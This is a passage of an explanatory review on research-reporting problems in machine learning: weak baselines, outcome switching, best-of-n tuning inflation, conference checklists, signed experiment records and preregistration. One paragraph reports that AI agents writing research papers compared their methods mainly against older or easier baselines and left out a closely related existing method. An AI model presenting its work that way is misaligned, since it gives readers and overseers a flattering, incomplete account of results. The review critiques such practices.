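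Of the 76 articles that claimed better performance, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article broke a rule, they counted it as passing that rule. They wrote to the articles' authors, who disagreed with the verdicts in six of the 15 replies. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in response to the replies.

They then repeated the comparisons from ten articles, mainly well-known ones on simple problems, using stronger baselines. The conventional method did better in seven. A network called the Fourier neural operator, which its inventors had described as up to 1,000 times faster, was seven times faster than the stronger baseline. Another solver, originally described as up to 80 times faster, was slightly slower, and its own developers had found much the same when they tried a stronger baseline. The ten articles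 were not a random sample, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole literature.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of outcome switching, which means changing the main measure of success after seeing the results. Three articles used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract. Nine measured performance in unusual ways that seemed to make the method look better or hide a poor result, and six gave running times for some equations but not others. These are only signs, because the articles' authors had not published plans in advance that could be compared with the final articles.

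McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that specialists know to be slower than conventional programs on these problems. The abstract mentioned relative speed or amount of computation in 80% of the winning articles and 8% of the others. This gap, the paper's most striking result, needs caution because the 76 articles were included only if they compared speeds somewhere, while the 60 did not have to. Of the seven articles in the slower group that compared speeds, five (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to 80%. Better evidence of missing negative results is that the other 53 articles left speed out entirely, although the researchers had run a conventional program to check accuracy and must have known how long it took. Some may have omitted it to hide a weakness, and others because they thought every reader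 already knew.

### How far the finding generalizes

McGreivy and Hakim limit their conclusions to fluid-related equations, where many machine learning researchers lack experience with conventional solvers. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) applies similar rules to a neighbouring field, in which programs decide where to place material in a structure. Language models found no evidence that the competing designs were equally good in 8 of 28 speed claims, while Yang and Wang themselves counted 11. A little over half of McGreivy and Hakim's 76 articles broke the equal-accuracy rule, so the fault was less common in topology optimization, though far from rare.

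The published timings of one method implied that it was 134 times faster than the conventional program. When Yang and Wang re-ran it on the same computer as an efficient conventional program that stopped once its design was as good as the method's, the advantage fell to 3.5 times. Of six other methods they re-ran, two kept their advantage, one lost part of it, one became slower than the conventional program, and two could not be compared fairly.

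Weak baselines also appear in studies that don't measure speed. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. These baselines matched or beat the published deep learning model on 12 of the tasks. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract results from 885 papers on networks of linked data, such as molecules or citations. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method.

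Ritzert's figure probably overstates how often authors neglect baselines. It compares each result with the best one on record, so the reference score is itself the best of several results and may be partly due to luck. A paper also counts toward the figure if just one of its many results is low, and the extraction may have combined results from different test conditions. On individual datasets, the share of low results was at most 29.6%.

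### Why a record full of successes proves little

Publication bias is only one possible explanation for the 93% success rate. Researchers choose problems on which they expect their method to do well, and they often keep revising it until it wins. A high success rate could also mean that the methods are good. In this field, weak baselines are a further explanation, because they make failures look like successes. The more of the 76 wins they account for, the fewer unpublished failures are needed to explain the rate.

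Direct evidence would need a list of the projects researchers began, including those they abandoned. Franco and colleagues had such a list for social science experiments. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that they found about two thirds of the null results had never been written up. McGreivy and Hakim had no such list for fluid equations, and they describe their case as evidence, not proof.

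Some unfavourable results do get published. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected comparisons between AI and older methods across 27 scientific disciplines. In 1,122 of them, a neural network replaced a statistical method or a conventional simulation, and the network performed worse in about a third of those.

Manso and colleagues also tested for one kind of selective reporting, whether papers were more likely to give numerical computing requirements when the network had performed better, and found no link (p = 0.814). This counts against the idea that researchers generally report more fully when their networks perform well. The test provides little evidence about whether they hide high computing requirements, because it sorted the cases by performance and not by those requirements. It also could not detect papers that left the requirements out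 entirely, since Manso and colleagues had excluded every paper that gave no indication of them. The 1,122 cases came from at most 268 papers, so they are not independent.

### AI systems that learn from a record without failures

Missing negative results may now also affect AI systems that plan experiments, because these systems learn from the published literature. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that they will inherit and amplify its bias. The paper defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from a published success rate of about 92%, which leaves a gap of 56 percentage points.

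Chauhan then supposes that an AI system favours positive findings when it searches the literature, summarizes what it found, and judges the result. Multiplying assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages gives an amplification of 2.18. Chauhan calls these factors "first-order estimates, not direct measurements". The factor for searching rests partly on evidence that researchers publish strong results more often than null ones. That tendency also helps to create the gap, so the calculation may count the same bias twice.

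Lee makes a similar argument, also without measurements. Neither author had tested whether the missing failures make AI systems too optimistic. Studies of what these systems write do not settle the question either. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), many papers written by AI agents compare their methods mainly with older or easier baselines. One agent's paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it. The agents may have learned this habit from published papers, or they may have searched the literature badly.

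Lee proposes giving language models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. If the models overestimated the failed trials' chances, that would suggest a bias towards success. The trials would have to be newer than the models' training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes. Even then, the overestimates could come from something else, such as training that rewards encouraging answers. Lee also suggests comparing medical fields to see whether the models' errors are largest where the published record overstates success the most.

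## Reporting rules, checklists and statistical remedies

A reader can correct for best-of-n inflation only if the paper reports n, and most papers don't. The easiest remedy is for authors to disclose how many settings and runs they tried. Stricter remedies require choosing the comparison, or deciding whether to publish, before anyone knows the results.

### Expected validation performance

In random search, researchers draw hyperparameter settings at random from fixed ranges, train a model with each, and keep the one with the best validation score. They usually publish only that model's test score. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers use the other validation scores as well, to report the expected best validation score after n trials for each tuning budget n up to the number of trials they ran.

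The estimate uses the same arithmetic as best-of-n. If V is the validation score from one random trial, the best of n independent trials is no higher than v with probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr)$$

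Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Dodge and colleagues use the observed proportions instead. Suppose four trials score 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40. For n = 1, each score has a weight of 1/4, and the estimate is the ordinary average, 0.350. For n = 2, the chance that both scores are at most 0.30 is (1/4)², or 1/16, and the chance that both are at most 0.34 is (2/4)², or 4/16. The weight of 0.34 is the difference, 3/16. The weights of 0.36 and 0.40 are 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 0.370. The calculation needs no new training because the trials have already been run.

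Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary. Substituting the observed proportions amounts to drawing from the four scores with replacement, so a quarter of the time both draws are the same trial and the second cannot improve on the first. Tang and colleagues instead average the maximum over every set of n different trials. The example has six pairs, whose maxima are 0.34 once, 0.36 twice and 0.40 three times, so the average is 0.377.

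| Tuning budget n | Dodge and colleagues' estimate | Tang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.386 | 0.400 |

The bias grows with the spread of a method's scores, so it can reverse a comparison. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, with 25 trials per method, the estimates for budgets of 20 or more put a simple network ahead of an LSTM that was actually better. The correction removes this bias but not the noise. In the table, the corrected figure for n = 4 is the highest score observed, which one lucky trial could have produced. Error bars are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues' 95% bootstrap intervals, built from 50 trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

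### Results that depend on the tuning budget

Dodge and colleagues used their method to compare logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, with a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten trials, and the neural network did better above that. After 50 trials of each, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. A paper that gave only these two numbers would rank the methods correctly for someone who can run 50 trials but mislead someone who can run only five.

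They also estimated how much tuning it would take to match published results. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected score reached the published one only after 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). BiDAF's developers, who had not reported this tuning, may have needed less time because experienced researchers can guess good settings, but a newcomer could not have known from the paper how much work to expect. In another case, a newly proposed model needed about 20 trials to match its published score while the simplest baseline needed two, which is the pattern unequal tuning would produce.

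Unequal tuning budgets cast doubt on a comparison when the method with the larger budget wins, because its lead may come from the extra tuning. A new model that loses to the LSTM Melis and colleagues tuned 1,500 times, for example, may still be the better design. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion.

Dodge and colleagues concede that giving both methods the same number of trials does not necessarily make a comparison fair. The methods have different hyperparameters, and researchers may know from years of experience which ranges are sensible for a popular method but not for a new one. Trials can also take different amounts of time. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, so equal time would have allowed logistic regression about 25 times as many trials.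 The formula also assumes independent random trials, so it does not apply when researchers tune by hand and base each choice on the last result.

### What checklists require

Several conferences now require authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. Joelle Pineau led the creation of an early one for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which made it compulsory in 2019. Authors had to state whether their paper gave the range of hyperparameters considered, the method used to choose among them, the exact number of evaluation runs, and error bars, which show the uncertainty in a score. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so many of the 36% presumably contained experiments.

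Dodge and colleagues extended this list with the number of tuning trials, the validation score corresponding to each test score, and expected validation performance. They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers that included experiments from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, and found that none met every item.

| Information reported | Share of 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test data | 92% |
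| Best hyperparameter settings (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Method of searching for settings | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of tuning trials | 10% |
| Bounds of the search | 8% |

Most authors gave the settings that performed best, but few said how many others they had tried. Without that number, readers could not have corrected for selective reporting, though the omission does not show that the authors picked favourable results.

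Other conferences adopted similar lists. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, included the validation score for each test result. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which the field's main conferences now share, draws on Dodge and colleagues' list. NeurIPS moved to a broader form covering ethics as well as experiments, and NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged taking some of the wording from the earlier list.

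NeurIPS asks authors on its 2026 form whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors may answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the data split. They may answer "no" if they justify it, and the form gives the example that error bars would require too much computation. NeurIPS generally does not reject a paper for a "no", but it does reject papers that omit the form.

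Another item on the form is more relevant to selection. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on omitted failed experiments. This could alert a reviewer to a large amount of unreported work, but authors need not say what the failed experiments found. The form no longer has a separate item for the number of runs.

### Whether checklists work

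Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme improved papers. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were accepted more often, but careful authors may have written better papers anyway. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, looked for an effect over a longer period. They collected all 56,800 papers that five leading conferences published between 2014 and 2024, and used a language model to examine the 52,328 that reported empirical research. They had developed their instructions to the model on 400 papers that people had already labelled. For each paper, the model recorded whether the authors had provided seven things:

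- open code
- open datasets
- the division of the data
- pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm)
- the hardware used
- the software versions used
- the experimental set-up

The share of papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%, and the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. To test whether checklists had contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted a trend line to each item at each conference before and after the conference introduced its checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. Documentation was already improving before the checklists arrived. If they had sped up the improvement, most of the 35 trends should have become steeper, but only 15 did, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.84).

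Hardware was the exception, with a trend that became steeper at all five conferences and went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year at NeurIPS. This item is easy to comply with because describing a computer takes one sentence and cannot make a result look worse.

The test could have missed a jump in documentation in the year a checklist arrived. If documentation then continued at its old pace, the jump would fall between the two trend lines and affect neither slope. The later trend for one conference, ICML, rests on only two years. At NeurIPS, which has the longest record with a checklist, five of the seven trends became steeper. This could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven about 23% of the time, and singling out NeurIPS after seeing the results is also a form of selection.

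A more basic limitation is that none of the seven items covers error bars, the number of runs or unreported experiments. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, using success rates from an earlier study that tried to reproduce 22 papers. Even if this estimate is right, a reproducible result can still be selected. If an author tries 20 seeds and publishes the code with the best one, others can easily obtain the same lucky score.

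### Records that authors cannot edit

A checklist records what authors say they did. Reviewers can rarely verify this, but they can check whether code was provided. In 2019, researchers said they had provided code for about 40% of NeurIPS submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that conferences rely on a record made during the experiment instead of trusting the results authors report. Authors would start their training program through a separate observer program, which computes digital fingerprints of the code, settings and printed results, and logs processor usage. The observer sends a combined fingerprint to an independent service, which signs it. If the authors later change a number in the record,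 the signature no longer matches. Keita and Homan have built such a system, K-Veritas, and suggest that conferences make signed records optional at first and eventually compulsory.

K-Veritas registers every run made under the observer, including failed and interrupted ones, because authors could otherwise sign only their best run. The final record gives the number of runs and how many the authors kept. The system cannot detect runs made without the observer, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. An author could try 20 seeds in private and then repeat the best one under observation, which would take only one extra run. The system therefore protects better against invented numbers than against seed picking.

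Failures also go unreported in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular collections of software for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the main score, and most dropped failures without any visible count. The paper proposes publishing the full record of each attempt, the rule used to turn the attempts into a score, and a list of what that rule left out. In its experiments, scoring the same saved outputs under a different rule changed the result by up to 20.9 points.

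### Paired tests for small gains

Other remedies make it harder for a lucky run to pass as an improvement. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends training the baseline and the new method with the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. If X and Y are the two scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

When a seed that helps one method also tends to help the other, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores varies less. For example, if both scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 2.8 to 2. Pairing helps less when the methods are so different that the same seed affects them in unrelated ways.

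Du allows a claim of improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference between methods lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. The sign-flip test assumes that, if the methods are equally good, each seed's difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The exact version compares the observed average with the averages under every combination of signs. With three seeds, there are eight combinations. Even if the new method does better on every seed, the all-positive and all-negative combinations are both at least as extreme as the result, so the p-value cannot be below 2/8, or 0.25.

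Du's procedure therefore never found a significant gain with three seeds. In a news classification task, the new version led by an average of 1.03 points. An unpaired Welch's test gave p = 0.003, and the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. The sign-flip value is slightly below the exact minimum of 0.25 because Du sampled sign combinations at random instead of listing all eight. Du presents the procedure's strictness as useful caution, but with three seeds it would find even a gain of 50 points non-significant. Du suggests that it can detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but with five the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A result below 0.05 requires at least six seeds and differences that overwhelmingly favour one method.

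Du's experiments do not show that the unpaired test was wrong. Du checked for false positives by comparing identical models trained with identical seeds, which gave identical scores, so no test could have found a difference. Colas and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared different runs of one algorithm. In those comparisons, Welch's test gave false positives only slightly more often than it should.

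Pairing runs by seed prevents authors from giving the new method its best seeds and the baseline ordinary ones. They could still run 20 pairs and report the six with the largest differences. A paired test is valid only if they fix the seeds in advance or report every pair they ran.

### Deciding before the results are known

In preregistration, as described in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public site with a time stamp, then report any departures from the plan. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before the experiments begin. If they accept it, the journal publishes the paper whatever the outcome. Reviewers therefore can't favor positive results, and authors have much less incentive to search for them.

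The best evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. Lee cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. Researchers chose their format, and those with riskier hypotheses may have preferred registered reports for the guarantee of publication.

Machine learning has tried preregistration only on a small scale. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, mention several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) lists such workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Because workshops are separate from the main programme, they did not change how its papers were reviewed.

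NeurIPS created a "Negative Results" category for its main programme in 2026. To qualify, a finding must be surprising, change how researchers approach an important question, and rest on deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. Most failed attempts to beat a baseline would not qualify. Reviewers also still decide after seeing the results, unlike with registered reports.

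One objection is that machine learning research is too exploratory to plan. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considers it impractical to copy the rules of medical research exactly, because researchers develop models by trial and error. It suggests regularly releasing new data or changing the official split between training and test sets, which would expose models that succeeded only on the old test set. Bell and Kampman answer that researchers can register the search procedure instead of the final settings, and can explore freely first if they keep that work separate from the experiment that tests the hypothesis.

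Preregistration is harder to enforce in machine learning than in medicine, where a trial needs patients and leaves many traces. A machine learning researcher can run an experiment overnight, see that it worked, and register it the next morning as if it were still planned. Preregistration and signed records would therefore work better together, as Keita and Homan also argue, though neither would cover runs made outside the observer.

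### The cost of repeated training

The most common practical objection to running multiple seeds is that large models cost too much to train more than once. Comparing two methods on six paired seeds takes 12 complete runs, which is easy for a small image classifier but infeasible for most large language models.

The objection does not apply to disclosure. Dodge and colleagues' curve uses trials that researchers have already run, and it takes almost no effort to state how many runs they made, how they tuned the baseline and which experiments failed. Disclosure is more valuable when experiments are expensive, because other groups cannot afford to repeat them. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If developers publish full records of their tests, others can re-analyse the results without paying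 for new tests.

High costs also limit some kinds of selection. A group that can afford only one full-size run cannot pick the best of ten seeds, but it can still choose among benchmarks, or among small trial versions before the main run. Its single score is noisy, though not inflated by seed picking, and no statistical method can estimate the variation between runs from one run.

Researchers can repeat the comparison on smaller models, where they have enough compute to run several seeds. This shows whether the gain is real at that size, but not whether it will persist in larger models. The optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, for example, lost most of their advantage over AdamW as the models grew. Researchers can then use a single large run to check whether the gain is still about the size they predicted, provided they stated the prediction beforehand.

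Bell and Kampman see high computing costs as a reason to use registered reports. Reviewers who read the plan first can point out a poorly tuned baseline or a missing ablation before the experiment is run, instead of asking for another training run after the money has been spent.
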